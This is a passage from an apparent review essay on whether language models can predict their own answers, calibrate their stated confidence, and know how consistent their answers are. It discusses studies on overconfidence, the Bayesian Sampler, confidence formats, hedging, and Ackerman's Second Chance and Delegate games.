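| Sample answers in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

A model fails the test if its score is above zero by more than chance would explain, and all three failed. The effect also depended on how the models labeled the samples. When they first had to state, correctly, that the samples came from the other emotion, their scores were indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers made them attribute the same samples to the named emotion, Gemma scored +0.094 and Llama +0.041, but Qwen's score stayed near zero.

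I think the test is more valuable than these results. When the researchers scored actual joy-steered answers the same way, they got values between −0.75 and −0.96. The reports without samples scored around −0.02, so they barely resembled the right answers, and there was very little accurate self-reporting for the samples to reduce. Shared words are also a crude measure of whether two answers express the same emotion, and users normally want a model to follow the examples in a prompt.

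The same logic applies to forecasts of a model's answers. A researcher could put another model's answers in the prompt and see whether the forecast for an unchanged question moves towards them. The researcher could also change the model and keep the prompt the same, which is roughly what Binder and colleagues did when they trained their model a second time. Their result counts against the simplest version of the outsider view, in which a model only recalls what it has read about chatbots.

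### Self-descriptions that lag behind behaviour

If models had good access to their own abilities, their predicted success rates should at least match their actual success rates on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Each model gave the probability that it would solve a task and attempted the task in a separate query. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before making its prediction.

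Every tested model from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards better forecasts. A model that observed its own competence directly would presumably forecast better as it became more capable, or at least know roughly how often it fails.

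Experience within a task didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave ten models longer software repairs, allowing up to 70 tool calls, such as file searches or test runs, and asked for a new estimate after each one. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

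These results fit the outsider view but don't establish it. The researchers didn't have one model forecast another's success, so they couldn't tell whether an outsider would have done as well. Solving a task also depends on its tests, not just on what the model writes, so a model might predict its own program well and still misjudge whether it works.

A newer and much rougher experiment found the opposite error. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The models underestimated themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to the self-estimate of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's smaller models. Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the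 changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming that they must be a model released after that date.

Variengien describes these preliminary findings as "quick experimental results". The suggested explanation is that a model's estimates of itself are based largely on text about earlier models, even though developers have since trained it on huge numbers of difficult tasks. This would explain why the estimates are low, because a model's training data mostly predates its release and so describes older, usually weaker models. An outsider who had read the same text would also underestimate the model.

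Sceptics also question the experiments in which a model seems to detect its own internal states directly. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations other than introspection. These could account for much of the apparent success, and Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller leaves open whether the leading commercial models are different, since outside researchers can't inspect them, but argues that researchers with access now have to show that they are.

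### What an outsider's forecast is still worth

Self-predictions can be useful even if the outsider view is right. Someone who wants to know which answers to distrust needs a forecast that separates stable answers from unstable ones, and it doesn't matter much whether the model bases that forecast on introspection or on the wording of the question.

Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract, or accepting at random, would earn nothing on average. After seeing some of their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down many more contracts and made considerably more money, although they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Once they accepted fewer contracts,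 their modest ability to rank the tasks was enough to raise their earnings. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

If an outsider can predict a model's changes as well as the model can, there is no particular reason to ask the model itself. A cheaper model could make the predictions, or one that the result doesn't affect. Song and colleagues argue that introspection matters in practice because it would let people do without external evaluators, and a self-prediction that only matches an outsider's doesn't offer that. Forecasts based on general knowledge will also tend to miss a model's peculiarities, such as an answer it keeps changing to a question that is easy for every other model.

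Another reply is that some studies may miss a model's advantage in predicting itself because the models differ in ability. Suppose a weaker model predicts other models with 50% accuracy and a stronger one with 60%, and each gains 10 points when it predicts itself. Both will then predict the weaker model with 60% accuracy, so the weaker model will seem to have no advantage. The stronger model will predict itself with 70% accuracy, and the weaker one will predict it with 50%. Averaged over both directions, the models predict themselves with 65% accuracy and each other with 55%, which recovers the 10 points. In the "Are you sure?" experiment, GPT-4o was the more capable model and predicted Llama only two points better than Llama predicted itself, so Llama could still have a small advantage that the comparison missed.

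This reply is weaker against the grammar study, because the OLMo twins had nearly the same ability and a model still had no measurable advantage over its twin. A better defence of inside knowledge there is that the models' stated judgements tracked any model's probabilities, including their own, so weakly that a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

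## The view that there is no settled answer to know, and how far stated probabilities move

Both views so far assume that a model has a settled answer, and they differ over how it could find that answer. A third view holds that the model often has no settled answer. If a user asks for the probability that Greece will leave the European Union by 2030, the model may have no estimate stored in its weights. It writes 12% because the prompt calls for a number, and in a fresh session it might write 20%. If it had predicted that it would write 12% again, it would have been wrong about its answer, but on this view it wouldn't have misjudged its own opinion, because it didn't have one.

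The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that no single belief lies behind a model's answers to differently worded questions about the same thing. The second is that a model makes up a new probability each time it is asked exactly the same question. The first could be true and the second false if a model had a separate but stable answer for each wording.

### Why a model might have no single belief

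According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a research scientist there, compares this to a book that recommends pizza on page five and pasta on page 17, where it makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. If nothing in a model reconciles its mechanisms, a question about its confidence may activate yet another, whose output need not match the others'.

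However, the comparison doesn't support the claim about repeats. Page five recommends pizza every time someone opens the book, so anyone who knows the text can predict what each page will recommend. Separate mechanisms could explain why a model contradicts itself when the wording changes, but they give no reason to expect different answers to the same wording.

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether language models have credences as people do, as mental states that help cause behaviour. They consider it plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. Other researchers have trained small classifiers that use a model's activations as it processes a statement to predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. The activations therefore contain information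 about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that they would also contain it if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And a state that separates true statements from false ones need not represent a degree of confidence such as 75%.

Even if models have credences, researchers may not be able to measure them. One method is to ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and read the probability of the token "Yes". But the model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely", so those tokens should count too. It could also write "probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities also change if the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the proposition is the same.

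Asking for a number avoids these problems but adds chance. The model's number is a random draw from several it could have written, so Keeling and Street argue that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. That is right, but a noisy measurement is still useful if repeated readings are close together. They similarly think one could plausibly infer that a model is about 95% sure if it answers 100 times, mostly with numbers from 93% to 97% and most often with 95%. They would want a temperature of 1 and no restriction on which tokens the decoder can pick, because a user could otherwise narrow the spread by changing these settings. They also note that nobody has explained why a credence should show up in the distribution of answers.

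Keeling and Street therefore don't go as far as the third view. They argue that current methods may fail to measure credences, which doesn't show that there are none.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, draw the stronger conclusion that models can't recognize their own inconsistencies and that training can't fix this. They argue that whatever a model learns to write about its own knowledge is still model output, so it will be exactly as inconsistent as the rest. They hold that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, so they count a model as knowing a fact only if it gives the same correct answer however the question is worded. When they asked seven older models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 nearly identical prompts for each person, none was consistent in general.

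They illustrate this with the musician Jon Micah Sumrall. In 2024 ChatGPT gave several birth dates for him between 1977 and 1980. When they asked whether it knew the date with certainty, it sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, but most often it suggested that it didn't know and gave a date anyway.

The example is fair, but the general argument doesn't follow from it. A model can consistently answer "I'm not sure when he was born" to one question even if the date it gives in answer to another keeps changing. Jacomy and Borra's own results suggest that a model could predict much of its inconsistency if it could tell famous people from obscure ones. Averaged over the models, consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page, which accounts for about half of the variation between people. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o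 mostly declined the questions on which its confidence had been low, which also counts against the idea that models generally can't tell which of their answers are unstable.

### Repeating exactly the same question

Researchers can measure how far a stated probability moves more easily than they can tell whether a belief lies behind it. When people judge the same probability more than once, their answers vary most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found the same pattern in four models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

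The researchers used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, or Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. They asked the models for the probability of each event and of combinations of the two, and told them to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. For all four models, the variance of the repeated answers formed an upside-down U when plotted against their average. In each family, the larger model's answers varied less than the smaller one's.

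Zhu and Griffiths connect this to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory that psychologists developed to explain human probability judgements. Suppose someone has to estimate the chance of rain on a random day. They recall or imagine N days and count the rainy ones, S. Because N is small, they don't report S/N. They move the estimate towards 50%, as if they had also seen b extra rainy days and b extra dry ones:

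estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

If nine of ten imagined days are rainy and b is 1, the estimate is 10/12, or 83%.

Let p be the underlying probability of rain in the person's mind. If the imagined days are independent, S has an average of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p). Adding b to S moves every estimate by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged, while dividing by N + 2b divides the variance by the square of that number. So:

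average estimate = (Np + b) / (N + 2b)

variance of the estimate = Np(1 − p) / (N + 2b)²

The product p(1 − p) is greatest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, which produces the upside-down U. The table shows results for two sample sizes, with b equal to 1 in both. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance of an estimate from the average.

| Underlying probability | Average estimate, N = 10 | Standard deviation, N = 10 | Standard deviation, N = 100 |
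|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 13 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.70 | 67% | 12 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.90 | 83% | 8 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.99 | 91% | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |

Anyone who plots the variance against the average estimate, as Zhu and Griffiths did, should see a parabola. If m is the average estimate, the two equations combine into:

variance = m(1 − m)/N − b(N + b) / (N(N + 2b)²)

A larger N lowers the curve and lets the averages come closer to 0 and 1, while a larger b pushes the averages towards the middle. The larger language models had lower and wider curves, as if they had drawn more samples.

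The "as if" is needed because nobody has observed a language model taking ten samples before it writes a number. Zhu and Griffiths argue that predicting the next word can amount to Bayesian inference about the event's probability. But their derivation treats the model's answer as its single most likely number, which would be the same on every repeat. The argument therefore explains the averages better than the spread, which in a language model comes from the decoder's random draws. They also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people take samples and random errors corrupt some of them, fits their data about as well.

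Some of the pattern may also come from arithmetic. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a variance greater than m(1 − m). If a model's answers average 99%, they have very little room to vary, whatever process generates them. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of a variance; for bell-shaped data, the estimate's standard error is about 70% of the true variance. So the upside-down U is probably real but is weak evidence of how models arrive at their numbers.

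A small experiment with newer models suggests much less movement. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 at temperature 0.7. In one part of the experiment, each model answered the same 15 questions in five fresh sessions. The average change in confidence between the first session and the fifth was less than one point for every model. Across questions, the standard deviation of that change was 1.5 points for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 2.0 points for Gemini. The difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single answer, so these figures imply a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points for a single answer.

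The 13 points in the table come from a worked example with an arbitrary N, not from a measurement, so comparing them with these figures does not show that models have become ten times as steady. The newer models also gave confidence of about 98% to 100% on factual and technical questions, which left hardly any room for movement, and they were rating their own answers instead of forecasting events. The Bayesian Sampler implies that stated probabilities should move most on questions where a model gives numbers near 50%.

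Something is also wrong with the data. Gemini's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.327 in the first fresh session to 0.005 in the second, while its stated confidence barely changed. For that to happen, accuracy would have to rise by about 30 points between two sessions that shared no information. A fault in the scoring is far more likely than the natural improvement in calibration that Harshavardhan infers. The confidence figures don't depend on how answers were scored, so they may be sound, but they deserve only modest weight.

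### Changing the wording or the scale

Small changes to an instruction seem to move stated confidence very little. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed but worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They used greedy decoding to rule out changes caused by random sampling. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's stated confidence across the versions that produced answers with the same meaning. Averaged over the models, this deviation was about one point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and two points on PopQA, which asks about both popular and obscure subjects.

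The models mostly stated similar confidence in an answer and in a rival answer that contradicted it, which suggests that their stated confidence did not reflect a settled opinion. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and compared the confidence a model stated for its most common answer with the confidence it stated for its rarest. After they allowed for ordinary variation between equivalent answers, the difference was 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA. On PopQA, the models' stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.61.

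A model that wrote 95% after every answer would be perfectly stable on these tests, even though the number wouldn't reflect a belief about any particular answer. Xia and colleagues simulate a forecaster that considers only how difficult a question is. It is almost perfectly calibrated and completely stable, yet it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A steady number therefore isn't enough to refute the third view, because a model can produce one out of habit, without any belief.

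Changing the scale has larger effects. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put 500 questions from each of six sets of factual and mathematical problems to five small Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They asked for confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100, and the second was a choice of five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, the model could answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer, losing 2 for a wrong one and scoring 0 for passing.

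If all three formats express the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Before the experiment, the researchers set a bar of 0.60 for the rank correlation between each pair of formats, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. All three pairs fell far short of it:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
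| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The models' passes contradict their stated confidence. A model with probability p of being right gains p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds, so a model that is at least 90% sure should always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had put their confidence at 90 or higher.

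The formats differ more than Ghosh and colleagues suggest when they call them slightly different prompts. Choosing whether to risk a penalty is a different task from writing a number, and a small model may handle the scoring rule badly even if its underlying confidence is steady. Also, 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation for a second format to match.

Random variation between repeats could also lower the correlations. Suppose numbers given in separate fresh sessions correlated at 0.5 with each other, and the same was true of the labels. The expected correlation between the two formats would then be at most about 0.5, even if both expressed the same underlying confidence. A fair test of whether the format matters would compare the correlation between formats with the correlation between repeats of one format. The figure of 0.126 shows that these numbers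 can't replace the labels, but not how much of the disagreement was caused by the change of format.

These results are compatible with those of Xia and colleagues, who found that confidence hardly moved. Their test measured movement in points, while Ghosh and colleagues compared rankings. Suppose a model gives four answers 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% under one wording, and 92%, 93%, 94% and 95% under another. No probability has moved by more than three points, but the ranking has reversed. When a model's stated probabilities are all near the top of the scale, they can stay nearly constant and still be useless for telling which answers to trust.

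The overall level of confidence also seems to change less than the ranking does when the scale changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models for their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and then as a percentage in a differently phrased question. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, all five were heavily overconfident on both scales, with stated confidence 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy on the decimal scale. For four of the five, the measured overconfidence shifted by less than 0.10 between the two scales.

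The models' stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they assigned to their chosen option. So asking such a model for its confidence can lead to a very different conclusion about how sure it is than reading its token probabilities. This gap fits Batson's picture of separate mechanisms better than anything in the data on repeats does. But it appeared on tests where the models did poorly. On easier tests, the calibration errors of the two measures were much closer.

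The wording of a prompt can even determine whether a model gives a readable confidence figure. With one paraphrase of the task, Mistral 7B, a small model, did so for only 0.2% of the questions in a sentiment test. With other versions of the prompts, the share across the five tests ranged from 29% to 100%. A study that drops unreadable replies could therefore report stable confidence figures for a model that often fails to give a readable one.

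### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models seem to state steadier probabilities, but the evidence is uneven. Zhu and Griffiths tested two model families and found that the larger model in each varied less across repeats. Xia and colleagues found that the way confidence responds to changes in language improved slightly with model size, but not consistently across models or methods of measuring confidence. Their trend also combined stated confidence with several other measures, such as token probabilities.

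Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models with between 1 and 8 billion weights and found no reliable relationship between a model's size and how much its accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. They measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst of four versions of a prompt. On the sentiment test, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, had a spread of 8 points, while Mistral 7B, almost twice as large, had a spread of 50. Across the five tests, the correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. This is compatible with the other results, because accuracy can change while stated confidence stays the same, as it would for a model that always writes 95%.

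### Asking again after the model has seen its own answer

In the main part of Harshavardhan's experiment, each model answered a question and then received four requests to elaborate, in the same conversation. The requests were neutral, such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?", so the user never expressed doubt. By the fifth turn, the model's earlier answers made up most of its input.

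| Model | Average change over five turns in one conversation | Average change over five fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 points | −0.6 points |

Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise as a model built on its own answers. Only Claude's confidence changed by a statistically significant amount, and it fell. Most of the fall came from open-ended questions with no single correct answer, from about 87% to about 78% on those questions. Its confidence on factual and technical questions stayed close to 100%.

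Claude's drop was larger than its variation between fresh sessions, so the conversation may well have had an effect. But there were only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended. The p-value for Claude was 0.029, which is above the stricter threshold of about 0.017 usually used when a study tests three models at once. Harshavardhan also reports two different sets of test statistics for Gemini. According to the method, the confidence prompt appeared once per question at a random point, although measuring change requires a number from both the first turn and the fifth.

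Even a solid result of this kind wouldn't show that Claude had no settled opinion at the start. Someone who explains an argument step by step may notice its weak points and reasonably become less sure.

### What a model could know about a number it hasn't settled

Supporters of the third view can point out that a model's probabilities often contradict each other. The rules of probability require that P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) equal zero for any two events A and B. Zhu and Griffiths calculated eight such sums from four models' answers to separate questions, and the results departed from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. One possible explanation is that the models may have had no coherent opinion to express.

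This doesn't follow, because the Bayesian Sampler assumes perfectly coherent underlying probabilities and still produces incoherent answers. The pull towards 50% adds the same extra term, b/(N + 2b), to each estimate. The sum above has two positive terms and one negative, so one extra term is left over. With N = 10 and b = 1, the sum averages about 8 points instead of zero. So the contradictions could come from the way a model turns a coherent opinion into a number.

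Random variation can also make sensible estimates contradict each other. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate sessions, how many species are in a genus of birds and how many are in the family that includes it. The genus can't contain more species than the family, so answers of 47 for the genus and 42 for the family can't both be right. But if the model's answers average 40 for the genus and 45 for the family, each with a standard deviation of 5, they will come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A researcher who asked each question only once could easily miss that the averages are consistent.

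There is also some evidence that models have an internal state steadier than the confidence they report. Ghosh and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and also sampled ten answers to each question. They then trained classifiers to predict, from the model's activations before it began to answer, whether those answers would disagree. The classifiers did well, especially on factual questions. Their predictions agreed moderately with the model's behaviour in most of the tests, while the model's stated confidence was nearly unrelated to either. This agreement would be surprising if there were no fact about how sure a model is until it writes a number. On factual questions, however, a simple program that counted the words in the prompt often did as well as the activations from the early layers, so some of what the classifiers detected may be information about the question rather than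 the model.

The strongest reply to the third view is that a fixed model, prompt and temperature always produce a distribution of answers, whether or not the model has beliefs. A forecast of that distribution's average and spread can be right or wrong. In the earlier Bayesian Sampler example, with N = 10 and b = 1, the next number will be between 33% and 67% about 89% of the time if the underlying probability is 0.5. If the underlying probability is 0.9, the next number will be between 75% and 92% about 93% of the time. A model that made up a number from ten imagined samples whenever someone asked could still give both ranges correctly, and it could add that the number is likely to move more in the first case.

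The lack of a settled belief therefore excuses a model for failing to name the exact number a random draw will produce, which no forecaster could do reliably, but not for predicting a range of two points when its answers to the identical prompt spread over thirty. The third view is stronger when the forecast doesn't specify the prompt. If a model's confidence depends on whether it must write a number, pick a label or risk a penalty, then "how confident will you be?" has no single correct answer, and the forecast has to specify the exact question.

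A correct forecast of the spread would not prove inside knowledge either. Stated probabilities near 50% move more than those near 0% or 100%, both in people and in all four models that Zhu and Griffiths tested, so a model could learn this rule from a psychology textbook. To show that it knows more than the rule, a model would have to predict which of two questions with the same average answer will produce more variable probabilities.

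## Can models tell how consistently they will answer the same question?

The simplest way to test the three views is to ask exactly the same question again in a fresh session. A model with inside information about itself should be able to predict its own answer distribution, even for two questions that look equally hard to outsiders. A model that predicts itself as an outsider would should do well only where the topic or wording indicates how stable the answer will be. On the third view, a model might be able to predict the distribution even if its answers don't reflect a belief.

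Researchers rarely ask a model directly how often its answers to the same question will agree. They usually measure something related, such as how firmly the model words an answer or when it passes a question to someone else.

### Early tests in 2023

One of the first experiments used number sequences that have more than one reasonable continuation. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. Neither answer is wrong, so the researchers could study consistency separately from correctness. OpenAI's models at the time averaged between 67% and 82% consistency, and more capable models were more consistent. But the models judged their own consistency badly, sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating it. They also usually assigned substantial token probability to alternative answers, even when their actual answers were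 consistent.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise what they would write. Four OpenAI models used greedy decoding to continue passages from 400 Wikipedia articles and the opening lines of 400 everyday dialogues. Each model then saw a passage with five possible continuations of one to six words. One was its own, three came from the other models, and one was the real text. After seeing one to ten solved examples, the model had to pick its own.

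Guessing would give 20%. The three smaller models scored about that, and the largest, davinci-003, scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on the dialogues. Longer continuations, which contain more clues, helped GPT-4 but not these models. The test accepted only a letter as a reply, so the smaller models may have had trouble with the format as well as with self-prediction.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are many generations old. Chen and colleagues also tested only a model's top answer, so a model could pass by recognising its own style even if it couldn't predict how often it would write something else.

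### Describing the whole range of answers

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, set models a harder task, which is to summarize the answers they would give to a question and how often they would give each one. For example, if a model asked for the main city of France would answer Paris about 75% of the time and Toulouse or Marseille otherwise, it should say something like "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille". The researchers wanted a way to score such summaries.

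They start from a definition. Let A be a set of answers that the model has already given, S a summary, and B one further answer. The summary is ideal if

I(A; B) = I(S; B)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone who reads the summary can predict the next answer as well as someone who reads all the earlier answers.

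Their metric, SelfReflect, turns this into a fill-in-the-blank test. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model, then 50 more, and remove one word at a time from the second group. A judge model guesses each missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the first 50 answers. If the summary is good, the judge's two sets of probabilities for the missing word will be nearly the same. The score is the average distance between them, so a lower score is better.

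To check the SelfReflect metric, the researchers compared good summaries with "almost-good" ones, which contained nothing false but left out some possibilities. SelfReflect scored the good summary higher 94.2% of the time, while a language model asked to rate the summaries did so only 47.9% of the time. The gap was larger when one summary expressed the model's uncertainty and the other gave only the most common answer. SelfReflect scored the first higher 95.0% of the time, and the rating model did so only 24.8% of the time. A study that relied on such ratings could therefore easily miss a model's failure to describe its uncertainty.

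Kirchhof and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models struggled to describe their own answer distributions. Sampling several answers first and having the model summarise them did work. The summary could help someone who wants to see the alternatives, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent model could summarise the same answers. This method also requires the repeated queries that self-prediction is supposed to avoid.

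### Do hedges match the variation?

Models also signal how stable an answer is through phrases such as "I think" and "probably". If a model writes "He was born in 1961" but gives a different year in half of its fresh sessions, its wording was too firm. Writing "possibly 1961" would have better indicated to readers that the answer might change.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a way to measure this. It compares a claim's decisiveness, defined as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone, with how consistent the model's answers are across repeated samples. The models did poorly. They hedged only when prompted to express uncertainty, and even then their average decisiveness fell only slightly.

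Later work has mostly kept this approach. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash splits each response into claims and scores how decisive each one sounds. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by its consistency across samples, because other measures matched the wording poorly in preliminary experiments. That choice probably makes the models look a little better than the other measures would have.

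Newer models' hedging still does not closely match how consistently they answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on the usual measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means a model's hedging is unrelated to its consistency.

These low scores don't prove that models lack the knowledge. Developers train chat models to give direct and helpful answers, so a model could have some information about its consistency without putting it into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to correct the wording by fine-tuning a model on answers hedged to match how consistent its sampled answers are. Another approach is to study models' behavior and ignore what they say about themselves.

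### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Second Chance game, a model first answers a set of questions. In a new session, it sees one of the questions again without its earlier answer and is told, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

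Some answers would change anyway because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore also ran a neutral version, telling the model that its earlier response had been lost in transmission and asking it to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers caused by the "wrong" message, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after the "wrong" message, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.375.

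Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on difficult science questions and obscure factual ones. Many changed their answers more often after the "wrong" message, and newer and larger models tended to do better. But even the best changed only about half as often as they should have. A model that picked at random from four options would change its answer 75% of the time, and every model tested changed its answers much less often than that.

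Ackerman checked three ways the models could have raised their scores without predicting themselves. One was picking at random, but nearly all the models beat chance on the questions they had first got wrong. Another was picking options that seemed implausible, which would have led them to avoid their second choice, the option with the second-highest probability in the first round. An interim report on the experiment, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives the figures for four models. When GPT-4o changed an answer, it moved to its second choice 43.5% of the time on the science questions and 73.1% on the factual ones, where chance would be about 33%.

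The models might also have made their choices noisier, as several spread their probabilities more widely in the game than in the first round. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. The interim report's conclusion was more cautious than the paper's. It suggested that all but one of the models might be using another strategy to make up for being unable to model themselves.

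Another result counts against self-prediction. If a model can work out its earlier answer, it should avoid that answer most easily when its confidence in it was high, because the answer to avoid is then clearest. Instead, in every case, models were more likely to change an answer the lower their confidence in it had been. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the message disturbs the model's preferences somewhat and changes the answer only where two options were close. The model would then usually move to its second choice, as Ackerman observed. Such a disturbance needn't make the model's choices noisier, so it could also pass the third check.

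The game also lacked a control in which Ackerman told each model that *another* model's hidden answer was wrong and asked for a different one. If a model avoided the other model's answers and its own equally well, it would be avoiding the obvious choice rather than its own choice in particular. On a conference poster for the same work, Ackerman (2026) accepts that models may have picked up general knowledge about themselves during training that followed the initial text-prediction stage.

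### Passing on the uncertain questions

Ackerman's other experiment, the Delegate game, is better evidence about consistency. The model sees a record of how well a teammate did on 50 questions. It can then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and the aim is for the two of them to get as many right as possible. A sensible player passes the teammate the questions it is least sure of answering correctly.

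Ackerman calculated the entropy of first-round answers for the models whose token probabilities were available. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, so it measures how inconsistent a model's answers would be. Most of these models passed more often on high-entropy questions, and the correlation was nearly 0.5 in the best case. These results control for clues that an outsider could see, such as the question's topic and length and the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

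So something about a model's own answer distribution seems to affect its decisions, even after controlling for the most visible signs of difficulty. The controls can't cover every sign, and models also relied heavily on misleading ones. For example, several were more likely to skip questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those.

Ackerman also asked the models how likely they were to be right. In most cases, these ratings followed the visible clues more closely than the game decisions did, and followed the entropy less closely. That fits the poor results for hedging. A model may use information about its consistency when it makes a decision, but still describe itself mostly from clues an outsider could also see.

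### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but the models learned two different things, one of which was how consistent their answers would be.

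The multiple-choice questions covered science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. Each model received a question and its options and made its prediction before answering, without written reasoning. The prediction came from a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's final internal activations into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe and part of the model together. They kept whole topics out of training for the test, so a model might train on surgery and pharmacology and then be tested on ophthalmology.

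Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy on the held-out topics was 0.73. Part of this increase may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated percentages, since the researchers made that change at the same time as the training.

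To find out what the models had learned, the researchers needed to separate accuracy from consistency. They read both from the original model's probabilities for the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is one minus the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This differs from the sum of squared shares, but both are high when one answer dominates. With four options, the two measures can come apart completely:

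| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% for the correct option, 1% for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
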